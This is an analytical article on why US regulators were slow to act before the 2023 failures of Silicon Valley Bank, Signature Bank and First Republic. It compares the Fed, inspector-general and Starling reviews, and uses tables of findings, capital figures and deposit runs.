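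The table compares the main steps. The Federal Reserve's summaries of the letters include only one reply deadline, so the other dates in the deadline column come from the liquidity rule and SVB's own plan.

| Problem | Examination or ratings cycle began | Letter | Days between | Deadline | On 10 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated deposits | 1 October 2018 | 6 March 2019 | 156 | None given | Closed |
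| Liquidity management | 16 August 2021 | 2 November 2021 | 78 | Buffer rule from 1 July 2022; SVB's own target for new borrowing, end of 2022 | All six findings open |
| Governance | 14 March 2022 | 31 May 2022 | 78 | Reply by 29 August 2022 | All three findings open |
| Ratings downgrade | 7 September 2021 | 17 August 2022 | 344 | None given | Memorandum in draft |
| Interest-rate risk | 30 November 2020 | 15 November 2022 | 715 | None given | Open |

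The examiners wrote up the liquidity and governance findings in less than three months, but the downgrade took nearly a year. Most of the fall in the bonds' value came before the first interest-rate finding.

### 31 findings, 54 findings and Bowman's claim

SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and the Federal Reserve had issued 54 since 2019. Accounts of the failure cite both totals, neither of which includes consumer-protection findings. All 31 open findings dated from June 2019 or later, which implies that supervisors had closed the other 23.

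Blockworks, citing the Federal Reserve's review, reported that other banks had around ten open findings each. SVB had 31, about three times the average, but the count is a weak measure of how much danger a bank is in because examiners can divide one problem into several findings. A single letter in October 2022 contained four about access to SVB's computer systems. Grouping the 31 findings by subject shows where they were concentrated.

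| Subject | Open findings | Of which MRIAs |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data security and suppliers | 15 | 7 |
| Liquidity | 6 | 2 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | 3 |
| Lending and loan losses | 3 | 0 |
| Compliance and sanctions | 2 | 0 |
| Interest-rate modelling | 1 | 0 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 |

Nearly half of the bank's open supervisory findings concerned technology, data and suppliers, which played no significant part in its failure. All seven findings that had been open for more than two years were in that group. The liquidity findings were 16 months old when the bank failed. Such a wait was normal for the Federal Reserve, and that pace was part of the problem at a bank that could lose its deposits in days.

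Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a stronger criticism in a speech in Bangkok on 14 October 2026, saying that none of the 54 findings addressed the bank's core financial risks, interest rates and liquidity, according to the Ritz Herald. She had called for an independent review of the failure in June 2023, and she announced its first results in September 2026 in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*.

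Taken literally, that claim is wrong. At least eight of the 54 findings were about those subjects: the liquidity finding of March 2019, the six of November 2021 and the interest-rate finding of November 2022. California's review also contradicts it, concluding that state and federal regulators had acted on "risk management, liquidity, and interest rate risk simulations", as quoted in the Times of San Diego. California criticized the regulators for not making the bank fix the problems fast enough.

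The claim is much stronger if "addressed" means "required the bank to reduce". In the Federal Reserve's summaries, the eight findings concern plans, limits, models and oversight, and none required SVB to sell long-term bonds, restore its hedges or hold a specified amount of extra cash. The record supports the narrower criticism Bowman made in a later speech. According to EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026), she criticized supervisors for citing 54 matters without ordering changes to the securities that contributed to the collapse.

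Even so, the findings on methods were relevant. The 2021 findings led to the stress test that revealed the $18 billion gap, and in criticizing the contingency plan, supervisors identified a weakness that mattered greatly in the bank's last two days. They could have used the stress test results to justify a stronger demand.

Bowman also said in Bangkok that supervisors knew about the interest-rate and liquidity risks at least nine months before the failure, which fits the surveillance report of June 2022. She had gone further in September, when, according to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026), she said that they "knew, or should have known" a year before the failure. "Should have known" is easy to defend, since by March 2022 examiners had seen the breached limits and written the liquidity findings. Whether they understood the danger by then is less clear. Some certainly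 had most of the facts by 1 December 2022, when the SVB team sent senior officials in San Francisco and Washington a memorandum reporting that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and warning that SVB might have to sell bonds at a loss to pay them.

### What was left of SVB's capital

SVB's unrealised losses rose from about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 to $17.7 billion a year later, more than the $15.5 billion of equity the bank reported. Of the $17.7 billion, $15.2 billion was on bonds held to maturity and $2.5 billion was on bonds "available for sale", which a bank may sell before they are repaid.

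Accounting rules had already deducted the $2.5 billion of losses on bonds available for sale from that equity, which leaves $15.2 billion of the $17.7 billion to subtract. SVB's regulatory capital reflected neither kind of loss. Adding the $2.5 billion back to equity approximates that capital, ignoring tax and smaller adjustments, and subtracting the full $17.7 billion from it gives the same result.

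| $ billion, end of 2022 | From reported equity | From approximate regulatory capital |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 15.5 | 18.0 |
| Losses on bonds available for sale | Already deducted | −2.5 |
| Losses on bonds held to maturity | −15.2 | −15.2 |
| What was left | 0.3 | 0.3 |

SVB therefore had about $300 million of capital left to support roughly $200 billion of assets, or 0.15 percent, far below the 2 percent line for a critically undercapitalized bank. Realising the held-to-maturity losses would also have reduced its taxes. At the 21 percent federal rate, the saving could have raised its capital to about $3.5 billion, still below 2 percent of assets, and SVB would have needed future profits to use the saving.

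The calculation has a weakness, because it counts the effect of higher rates on the bonds but not on the deposits. A deposit that pays little or no interest becomes more valuable to a bank as rates rise, since replacing it would cost more. If SVB's customers had stayed, the bonds would eventually have repaid in full and the bank might have earned enough to recover. But deposits lose that added value when customers leave, and SVB's customers were already leaving or asking for interest. Its wholesale borrowing, which cost more than most deposits, rose from $121 million in the first quarter of 2022 to $18.4 billion in October.

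In February 2023, staff cited SVB to the Board of Governors as an example of a bank at risk, reporting that its unrealised losses had equalled 110 percent of its capital the previous September. The supervisory team's proposed ratings that winter still kept SVB's liquidity score at 2.

### 8–10 March 2023

On Wednesday 8 March, SVB's parent announced that the bank had sold almost all its available-for-sale bonds, at a loss of $1.8 billion, and that it planned to raise new capital. California's review put the planned amount at $2.25 billion, according to JD Supra, while the OIG put it at $2 billion. Supervisors had not discussed the plan much with the bank beforehand. The same day, Silvergate, another California bank, announced that it was closing. SVB's customers began to question on social media whether their bank was solvent.

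On Thursday depositors withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of SVB's $166 billion of deposits and 2.7 times its reported equity. That averaged $1.75 billion an hour over 24 hours, compared with about $87 million an hour over the eight days of Washington Mutual's final run.

SVB needed to borrow against its bonds immediately but was not prepared to. It had pledged little collateral to the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to banks, and had never tested borrowing there. It could not quickly move securities to the window from the institutions that held them, and it had not signed up for another Federal Reserve lending facility. Examiners had criticised the bank's untested funding sources in November 2021, but it had only partly fixed the problem. The Federal Reserve's reviewers doubted that better preparation would have saved SVB from a run of this size, but thought that poor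 preparation may have sped up its failure.

By Friday morning customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion. Together with Thursday's withdrawals, that came to about 86 percent of the bank's deposits. California's DFPI closed SVB that morning, about two days after the announcement, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC first estimated the cost to the insurance fund at about $20 billion and lowered the figure to about $16.1 billion in May.

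## The competing explanations of the Fed's delay at Silicon Valley Bank

Three major reviews have tried to explain why supervisors who had recorded SVB's weaknesses did so little to make the bank fix them. The Federal Reserve (2023) published the first on 28 April 2023. Its staff wrote it under Michael Barr, then vice chair for supervision. The Fed's inspector general published the second in September 2023. The third is from Starling, a consulting firm hired under Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's post. Bowman announced its preliminary findings in London on 18 September 2026.

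The reviewers agree on much of what happened but not on why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If looser rules slowed the supervisors, Congress and the Federal Reserve could tighten them, but tighter rules would not fix the problem if examiners avoid hard decisions whatever the rules.

### What each review blamed

Barr's review reached four main conclusions. The first three were that SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks, that supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable the bank had become, and that supervisors did too little about the problems they found. In the fourth, Barr blamed two policy changes made before he took office: tailoring (the 2019 easing of rules for large banks below the biggest size classes) and a change in the stance of supervision. He said these had impeded supervisors by "reducing standards, increasing complexity, and promoting a less assertive supervisory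 approach", as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Fed Lists Supervisory Failings in SVB Collapse*.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general focused on how the Fed organised its work. According to PYMNTS's *SVB's Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed's Watchdog Wants to Know Why*, the inspector general found that the regional team's approach did not evolve with the bank, that the handover to the large-bank team was poor, and that the Fed did not closely scrutinise SVB's bonds as interest rates rose. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk* reports that the Fed staffed the new team late because it waited until SVB formally qualified as a large bank. The inspector general recommended guidance telling large-bank examiners to assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators.

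Starling concluded that supervisors knew, or should have known, about SVB's main vulnerabilities by March 2022. It blamed their inaction on a long-standing culture of risk aversion and on confusion over who could make decisions. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Liezel Once, 2026) gives the fullest account of Bowman's announcement, including the explanations Starling rejected.

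| Possible cause | Barr, April 2023 | Inspector general, September 2023 | Starling, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVB's condition and management | Directors and managers failed to manage basic risks | Directors and managers failed to manage basic risks | Bond losses above capital, deposits prone to run, poor preparation to borrow |
| Slow supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tailoring | Contributed | Not among the three findings | Did not cause the delays |
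| Policy under Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor | Raised the burden of proof on examiners | Not among the three findings | Did not cause the delays |
| Culture among supervisors | Too much gathering of evidence and seeking of consensus | Not among the three findings | Risk aversion and unclear authority |

### What tailoring changed for SVB

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required stricter rules for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of May 2018 raised that threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve decide which rules should still apply to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Board of Governors sorted large banks into four categories, and SVB's parent entered the lowest in 2021. Barr said these changes lowered SVB's supervisory, capital and liquidity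 requirements, according to Shearman & Sterling's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with 30 days of withdrawals, using a fixed formula instead of the bank's own model.

| Requirement | Before the 2018 law and 2019 rules | As applied to SVB |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision by a large-bank team | From $50 billion in assets | From $100 billion |
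| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full ratio from $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure; a lighter version from $50 billion | None |
| Bank's own liquidity stress test | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Losses on available-for-sale bonds | Reduced regulatory capital from $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure | Did not reduce it |
| Federal Reserve stress test | Every year | Every two years, with SVB's first due in 2024 |

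Barr's reviewers estimated that SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the full liquidity coverage ratio in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. But the full version applied to a bank of SVB's size only if it had at least $10 billion of foreign exposure. The lighter version required 70 percent of the full amount. SVB would have met it in both months, with about 91 percent in December and 83 percent in February.

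Even the full ratio would have required far too little liquidity to cover the run. Its formula assumes that ordinary companies withdraw 40 percent of most uninsured deposits over 30 days, while SVB's customers withdrew or tried to withdraw 86 percent of all deposits in two days. The ratio might have helped earlier by limiting the supervisors' discretion. They accepted SVB's explanation of the $18 billion gap in its own stress test, but a shortfall on a fixed, published ratio would have been harder to explain away.

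The changes to capital rules mattered less. Counting the $2.5 billion of losses on available-for-sale bonds would have cut SVB's regulatory capital from roughly $18 billion to $15.5 billion at the end of 2022, still well above its minimum. The much larger losses on bonds held to maturity did not count under either set of rules. An earlier Federal Reserve stress test would probably have missed the danger too, because the 2022 test assumed a severe recession with short-term interest rates near zero, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argued that neither deregulation nor the capital rules explained the collapse, and these figures support that view on capital.

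Tailoring probably did more harm by keeping SVB's supervisory team small. After the 2018 law, the Federal Reserve doubled the threshold for its large-bank group to $100 billion. According to Barr's reviewers, this delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. During those years, a lead examiner and three or four others covered the bank, and the scheduling model allotted them 50 hours a year to review liquidity. The large-bank team wrote six liquidity findings within three months of starting its first major examination. A similar team in 2018 or 2019 might have found the same faults before SVB's deposits multiplied. The rule that exposed the $18 billion gap would also have applied years sooner.

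None of this explains why supervisors were so slow in 2022, when the larger team was in place and had already written its findings. According to Liezel Once, Bowman said that "the delays in supervisory action were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate". That is plausible for 2022 but too broad for the whole period from 2018, because tailoring postponed the examinations and tests that revealed the problems. Barr and Starling can both be largely right, since Barr was explaining both how SVB became so weak and why supervisors did not act.

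### Quarles and the burden of proof

Barr's evidence for a change in supervisory policy came mainly from interviews. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion and show due process before acting. Barr's reviewers acknowledged that no formal policy had required this. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's most interesting conclusions "also the most nebulous".

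Quarles became vice chair for supervision in October 2017. In announcing Starling's findings, Bowman said that no directive from Quarles had caused the delays and that he had stepped down in October 2021, before SVB's vulnerabilities were most apparent. But Barr's reviewers had described informal pressure and had not claimed to find a directive. To refute them, Starling would have to show that the pressure did not exist or made no difference.

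Quarles had left before 2022, so he could not have ordered examiners to hold back that year. His departure does not settle what happened while he was in charge. During his tenure, examiners proposed only non-binding advice on SVB's interest-rate risk, and officials dropped a planned memorandum of understanding over its technology. The Federal Reserve's reviewers also found that a letter sent to SVB before its management rating fell contained enough criticism to justify considering a downgrade. In it, examiners described the managers as "reactive as opposed to proactive" in identifying some risks.

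In 2021, while Quarles was still vice chair, the Board adopted the rule against enforcing guidance as if it were law, and the rule remained in force after he left. GAO thought it might have delayed action at SVB. The rule was not a directive from Quarles, but it is better evidence of a higher bar for examiners than recollections of a change in mood.

The delays continued after Quarles left, which is evidence against giving him most of the blame. In the autumn of 2021, officials postponed SVB's ratings by six months to collect more evidence. His post stayed vacant until Barr took office in July 2022, and the memorandum announced the following month was still a draft when the bank failed. If Quarles's policy had been the main obstacle, supervisors might have moved faster under a vice chair who disagreed with it. However, Barr had less than eight months to change their habits, and one slow memorandum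 is limited evidence of whether he could.

Starling had earlier repeated the accusation it now rejects. In May 2023, Starling Insights' *Could the Fed Have Avoided SVB's Collapse?* summarised media reports that senior Federal Reserve officials had discouraged examiners from investigating problems at SVB and other banks. It quoted a claim of "messaging that fewer issues should be escalated". Because the firm was summarising the press, it was free to reach a different conclusion after doing its own research, but readers need to see what it learned that contradicted those claims.

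### Risk aversion and unclear authority

According to Starling, some staff believed it was safer to do nothing than to act without being certain they were right. Confusion over who had the authority to decide made this worse. The economist Amit Seru, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتحسين الرقابة على المصارف* ("Artificial intelligence and improving bank supervision"), explains why such caution can be rational for an individual. A supervisor who acts and is wrong faces criticism from politicians and bankers. If the supervisor waits, the problem may disappear, or emerge so late that it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

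Earlier evidence supports the explanation. David Beim found a similar culture at the New York Fed in 2009, eight years before Quarles took charge of supervision, though that was a different Reserve Bank from the one that supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Bankregblog notes that Barr's reviewers themselves cited earlier findings of risk aversion.

The confusion over authority is easier to see in the SVB record. The federal and state offices that had to approve the memorandum of understanding passed it back and forth for seven months. But the SVB team's memorandum of 1 December, the Federal Reserve's *Recession Readiness* (2022), went directly to the Board's supervision division in Washington, so from that date at the latest, ignorance there cannot explain the delay.

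Risk aversion is difficult to test as an explanation because it fits almost any delay. It also has to explain why cautious staff sent SVB 54 findings. Issuing a confidential, unenforceable finding was probably less risky for them than issuing a downgrade or an order.

Some critics think the examiners focused on the wrong subjects. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) compared their work to management consulting and argued that they needed to use their existing powers on the core risks to a bank's finances. The many technology findings and the postponed examination of interest-rate risk fit this criticism, so misplaced attention helps explain why the interest-rate finding came so late. It explains much less about the liquidity delay, because examiners had identified the liquidity problem in 2021 and still did not make the bank fix it.

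Starling's date of March 2022 is too early for one of the three vulnerabilities it named, that SVB's unrealised losses exceeded its capital. Those losses were only $1.6 billion at the end of 2021, and the Federal Reserve did not begin raising rates until that March. Supervisors could have known by then that SVB was badly exposed to higher rates, but the bank had not yet suffered the losses that made it effectively insolvent.

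The case is stronger for liquidity. PYMNTS's *New SVB Report Says Finance Risks Can't Be Handled at Meetings Speed*, on a later report about the failure, describes an April 2022 projection from SVB's improved liquidity framework. It showed a $35 billion funding gap under 30 days of stress, nearly twice the gap recorded that August. If supervisors saw the projection at the time, they knew about a severe shortfall almost a year before the run; otherwise, it is evidence only of what the bank knew.

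### Whether social media caused the run

Barr suggested that social media, a closely connected group of depositors and modern banking technology might together have changed the speed of bank runs. Charles River Associates, a consultancy Starling commissioned to examine the role of social media, found no evidence that it started or accelerated the run on SVB. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, 96 percent of the social media discussion of the run appeared after the failure had become inevitable.

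That percentage is weaker evidence than it appears. It depends on when the analysts considered the failure inevitable, and a bank's collapse would produce many posts in any case. The remaining 4 percent could still have mattered if large depositors read those posts. A study of public posts would also miss private messages among company founders and investors. The finding casts doubt on the popular idea that social media caused the run, but it does not show how depositors coordinated.

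Examiners had recorded the danger of sudden withdrawals at Silicon Valley Bank in 2019. Supervisors did not need to foresee a new kind of panic to recognise that danger, so the panic's novelty is a weaker excuse for their delay.

### The reviewers' own interests

Barr oversaw the Federal Reserve's supervision during the last months before SVB failed, so he was reviewing his own organisation and, in part, himself. Blaming his predecessor's policy also shifted some responsibility to the period before he arrived. The reviewers cautioned in their preface that they had written with hindsight and in a short time, and that longer work could lead to different conclusions. Barr's best defence is that the Federal Reserve released the confidential examination documents with the review, which allowed outsiders to check much of it.

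The inspector general had the least at stake of the three, since that office neither supervised SVB nor wrote the 2019 rules.

Bowman voted for those rules as a Federal Reserve governor. Two weeks after Barr's review appeared, she defended tailoring and contested his findings (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman defends regulatory 'tailoring'*). She later questioned the impartiality of the early reviews, according to American Banker. When she announced the external review in March 2026, she called the collapse "really a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). After Starling delivered its early findings, she said they supported her call for new reporting practices (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). Starling's findings may still be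 correct, but its client had taken a public position on the main question before the firm began.

Democrats in Congress objected to the choice of Starling well before the firm reported. In February 2026 they asked what the review would cost and how the Federal Reserve had selected the firm, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Democrats demand Fed release info on bank supervision changes* (2026). In a letter of 3 June published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers told Bowman that Starling "appears to be deeply connected" to Quarles. A letter to the inspector general on 14 July, also published by the committee (2026), questioned whether a new review was a waste of public money and cited reports that Starling had asked for two extensions and wanted better contract terms.

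Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called the September findings "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". She also has a position to defend, since she opposed the 2018 law. Bowman replied to such criticism that the purpose was to learn lessons, not to assign blame. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* defends the new effort by arguing that the first was rushed, internal and limited in scope, and that distance allows a more objective view.

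Stephen Scott, Starling's founder, has promised an apolitical investigation. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reports that several of SVB's independent directors spoke to him, while several former Federal Reserve employees refused. This could distort the evidence whatever Scott's intentions, because the directors have reason to emphasise the supervisors' failings, and the former employees could have told him whether the pressure Barr described was real.

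### Common findings and unpublished evidence

All three reviews found that supervisors took too long to respond to serious weaknesses at SVB. Seru adds that the 2023 and 2026 reviews, despite seeming to conflict, both identify cultural biases and incentives that favour inaction. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023), which covered Barr's review, likewise described cultural problems that made supervisors unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers. Barr and Starling therefore agree that reluctance to act was a large part of the problem, but disagree about how much of it came from policy between 2017 and 2021.

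Starling's September findings did little to settle that disagreement. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, reported that the preliminary document assessed the conclusions of three earlier government reviews. The Federal Reserve did not release the full report that month, and Starling's co-founder, Erich Hoefer, said the firm could not share it without its client's permission. Hill (2026), in *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*, reported that Warren asked in October who had allowed some outside experts to see a report early.

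Bowman cited the review again in testimony published on 30 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), she said the review had found that supervisory action failed to address SVB's vulnerabilities, and that she had drawn on it in restructuring the Federal Reserve's oversight. Testing the exoneration of Quarles would require different evidence, above all what examiners told Starling about the burden of proof before and after October 2021. The Federal Reserve also commissioned Starling to study the other bank failures of 2023, which the September findings did not cover.

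## Signature Bank and First Republic under the FDIC

Signature Bank failed on 12 March 2023, two days after SVB, and First Republic Bank followed on 1 May. Both had state charters, stayed outside the Federal Reserve System and had no holding company, so the FDIC was the only federal agency responsible for their safety and soundness. Explanations specific to the Federal Reserve, such as Quarles's policies or the slow handover to a new team, therefore cannot explain what happened at these two banks. The FDIC also had its own insurance fund at stake.

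The FDIC's chief risk officer led an internal review of each failure, with staff from outside the supervision division. The FDIC (2023) finished the Signature review in about a month, and the First Republic report followed that September. Each failure also required a material loss review, and the FDIC's inspector general hired the firm Cotton & Company to write both.

### Five years of liquidity findings at Signature

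Signature opened in New York in 2001. It lent mainly to businesses and owners of commercial property, and took large deposits from mid-sized companies. Its assets grew from $43.1 billion at the end of 2017 to $118.4 billion at the end of 2021. By then cryptocurrency businesses had deposited $28.7 billion, about 60 clients held 40 percent of all deposits, and 92 percent of deposits were uninsured.

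In its 2018 examination, the FDIC told Signature's board to bring the bank back within its own liquidity limits. In 2019, it found that the bank had no adequate plan for raising cash in a crisis and that its stress test and internal controls were weak. It lowered the liquidity score from 2 to 3 and made the crisis plan a matter requiring board attention, which was still open when the bank failed. This was a stronger response than the Federal Reserve's at SVB, where the liquidity score stayed at 1 until August 2022. But the FDIC repeated much the same criticisms in 2020, 2021 and 2022 while the bank more than doubled in size.

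| Examination year | Annual report sent | Days after year-end | Liquidity score | Management score | Composite | Open liquidity recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | July 2018 | 212 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2018 | July 2019 | 212 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2019 | October 2020 | 276 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 2020 | November 2021 | 323 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| 2021 | December 2022 | 347 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

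FDIC staff said that Signature's executives were generally dismissive of their findings and sometimes made changes only to placate them. In 2021 cryptocurrency deposits passed the bank's limit of 10 percent of total assets, and management raised the limit to 35 percent without proper analysis. Examiners gave managers a paper on the role of uninsured deposits in the failures of Washington Mutual and IndyMac. The managers replied that their clients were loyal, and in the bank's last days they were still insisting that "SBNY is not like WaMu or IndyMac."

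The FDIC's regional managers did not lower the liquidity score to a 4 because Signature held almost $30 billion in cash at the end of 2021, which made that score hard to justify. OTS had reasoned in a similar way about WaMu's profits. By the end of 2022, Signature's cash had fallen to $6.1 billion, after depositors withdrew a net $17.6 billion and the bank made more loans.

Signature's large cash balance was a poor reason to keep its management score at 2. The FDIC's reviewers concluded that the agency should have downgraded the score to 3 in the second half of 2021, when examiners had just repeated their liquidity findings and the bank was growing without restraint. The downgrade would probably have moved the composite rating to 3 and supported an enforcement action. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023) likewise found that the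 agency had missed several chances to downgrade the management score.

Signature was under no enforcement action when it failed. The FDIC was considering a formal order over money-laundering controls and a separate action over liquidity and risk management, but had not decided what form the second would take. On 11 March, the day before the closure, the FDIC downgraded the bank's composite rating from 2 to 5. At that point, Signature had three open matters requiring board attention and 49 lesser recommendations. Examiners had drafted ten more matters for the board but had not sent them.

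### Vacancies in New York

The FDIC authorised five examiners for Signature's dedicated team from 2018 to 2021 and seven in 2022. The team had at least one vacancy 60 percent of the time from 2017, and 17 different people served on it. When the examiner in charge left at the end of 2021, the regional office advertised the post twice and found no qualified applicant. It gave the job to a supervisor who kept his existing duties. Across the New York region, an average of 40 percent of large-bank posts had been vacant or filled temporarily since 2020. Officials blamed the cost of living, better pay elsewhere and the difficulty of the work.

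These shortages delayed the examiners' letters. Each of the three liquidity reviews that began between 2019 and 2021 took 221 to 262 days from start to letter, while the Federal Reserve took 78 days for its liquidity review of SVB. In March 2022 experienced examiners began reviewing how Signature was governed, and in May they told the bank's managers about serious weaknesses. The FDIC's regional managers then held back the letter for eight months because they had not yet issued the annual report for 2021. In that report, sent in December, they called the board's oversight satisfactory. The letter, sent 41 days later, was much harsher. Signature's reply was due on 9 March 2023, the day before the run, and the bank had asked for more time.

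Vacancies explain less about the FDIC's failure to escalate. Temporary staff filled many of the gaps, and examiners worked slightly more hours than planned in the 2022 cycle, so the team lacked experience and continuity more than time. The regional office cancelled or postponed 14 reviews planned for 2017 to 2021, but none was about liquidity. Above all, the FDIC had given Signature written liquidity findings in July 2020 and July 2021, so the officials who kept the management score at 2 in November 2021 already had the evidence for a 3.

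The FDIC's reviewers held regional managers responsible for setting priorities and for escalating when a bank did not respond. They did not accept vacancies as an excuse, although an agency that blames vacancies for its mistakes also makes a case for more staff and better pay.

### Favourable ratings at First Republic

First Republic, in San Francisco, was nearly twice Signature's size, with $212.6 billion of assets at the end of 2022. It offered wealthy households large mortgages, many of them interest-only, to win their deposits and investment business. Since 1985 the bank had lost only 0.08 percent of what it had lent.

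Examiners admired First Republic and found its managers quick to fix problems. The examiners issued 16 safety and soundness recommendations between 2018 and 2022, and the bank had dealt with all but two by the end.

| | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Composite in last annual report | 2 | 2 |
| Management score | 2 | 1 |
| Liquidity score | 3 | 1 |
| Open matters requiring board attention before the run | 3 | 0 |
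| Other open recommendations | 49 | 2 |
| Last annual report, days after year-end | 347 | 124 |
| Estimated loss to the insurance fund | $2.4 billion | $15.6 billion |

The FDIC carried out every review it had planned at First Republic and generally sent its letters on time, but this did not make its supervision tougher. Most officials thought the team had enough staff, although one disagreed. The hours spent on the bank fell by 11 percent between 2018 and 2022 while its assets doubled. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* put the cost of the failure at more than six times Signature's.

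First Republic's main danger was interest-rate risk, because its customers preferred long fixed-rate mortgages, which lose value when rates rise. Management relied on growth to offset this, since new lending and adjustable-rate loans together moved roughly half the portfolio to current rates each year. This worked only while the bank kept attracting cheap deposits and new borrowers. Examiners noted in their plan for 2022 that a sustained slowdown could hurt the bank, but in every annual report they described the growth strategy as the key to controlling the risk.

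In the second quarter of 2022, First Republic breached its own limits on the economic value of equity, as SVB had. The bank's model projected that a further rise of three percentage points in interest rates would cut this value by 50 percent, against a limit of 30 percent. In the third quarter the projected drop was 120 percent, so the same rise would leave the bank's liabilities worth more than its assets. The median for large banks that quarter was 6 percent, but the examiners at First Republic did not have that comparison. FDIC headquarters supplied it to the reviewers after the bank failed.

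Examiners learned of the first breach in August 2022. They reviewed the bank's market and funding risks in September but did not mention the breach in their October letter. In November they learned that the board had decided only to monitor the problem. They planned to lower the score for market risk in the annual report due in May 2023, but the bank had failed by then.

Examiners had also noticed the funding risk. Uninsured deposits were 75 percent of First Republic's total at the end of 2021, above the bank's own caution level of 70 percent, and the examiners' 2020 plan had noted that bad publicity could have a magnified effect on such depositors. The clients' loyalty reassured them, since the largest had been with the bank for eight years on average and used 24 of its services. In 2021 the examiners criticised how the bank had handled model changes that reclassified about $19 billion of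 recent deposits as long-term. Without those changes, First Republic would have breached its limits. The criticism was still unresolved in May 2022, when the FDIC raised the bank's liquidity score from 2 to 1, an upgrade that the FDIC's reviewers called "too generous".

Before March 2023, the FDIC had almost nothing formal to escalate at First Republic. The two open recommendations concerned the management of financial models, and examiners had never written a finding that required the bank to reduce its interest-rate exposure or its reliance on uninsured deposits. They had grounds for such a finding from August 2022, and stronger grounds from November, when they knew that the board had accepted losses far outside its own limits.

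The FDIC showed forbearance at Signature, recording the bank's weaknesses without applying the rating they warranted. At First Republic, examiners mainly deferred to the managers, accepting their argument that growth and loyal clients would protect the bank, and so judged the risk acceptable. Banking Exchange's *FDIC “Missed Opportunities” in First Republic Bank Supervision* reports that the inspector general's review found the FDIC should have acted earlier, lowered some scores and reassessed the uninsured deposits.

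### Whether earlier action would have helped

Signature's customers withdrew 20 percent of its deposits on Friday 10 March, as panic spread from SVB. BNN Bloomberg's *FDIC Says Signature Oversight Hampered by Lack of New York Staff* quotes the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, as saying that this took a "matter of hours". If deposits were still close to their year-end level, the sum was about $18 billion. The weaknesses that examiners had described since 2019 now hampered the bank's response. Managers struggled to work out how much they needed to borrow and approached the Federal Home Loan Bank too late in the day. They were counting on borrowing against loans that the New York Fed had refused for months to accept as collateral. Signature got through Friday only because the two lenders arranged emergency funding just before the payment system closed.

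By Sunday afternoon customers had asked to withdraw $7.9 billion on Monday, and the FDIC calculated that Signature could raise at most $3 billion. The $4.9 billion shortfall was less than 5 percent of the bank's assets, and the bank had added almost $10 billion of loans during 2022. If an enforcement action in late 2021 or early 2022 had made it keep that money in cash, it could have paid all the requests pending that Sunday. The FDIC would have had more than a year to obtain and enforce such an action. But nine-tenths of the deposits were uninsured and the requests were still growing, so the extra cash might only have delayed the failure by a few days. Earlier action could plausibly have saved Signature, and more plausibly than SVB, where customers asked for another $100 billion on the second morning.

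First Republic lost about $25 billion of deposits on 10 March and $40 billion on the following Monday. By 24 March it had lost $96 billion, more than half of what it held at the end of 2022. Monday's withdrawals were nine times its year-end cash. Its stress tests had assumed that withdrawals would build up over 30 days or more. No liquidity buffer that supervisors normally require could have covered the withdrawals.

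First Republic survived for seven weeks by borrowing, helped by $30 billion that 11 large banks deposited on 16 March. Its longer-term problem was that it had replaced cheap deposits with expensive borrowing, while its mortgages were worth $22 billion less than their book value. That made it hard to sell assets or attract new capital. Earlier action on interest-rate risk could therefore have helped more than holding more cash.

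The FDIC's reviewers thought that examiners could have pressed First Republic from the second half of 2021, but acknowledged that managers would have resisted because growth was strong and rates were low. The bank then made almost $40 billion of loans in the first half of 2022. A demand in August 2022 would have come after those loans and after much of the rise in rates. The bank could still have raised more capital, but the $397 million it raised in February 2023 fell far short of filling a $22 billion gap. The reviewers would not say whether earlier action would have prevented the failure, but they said it would have made the bank more resilient. That seems right for action in 2021 but may be optimistic for action in August 2022.

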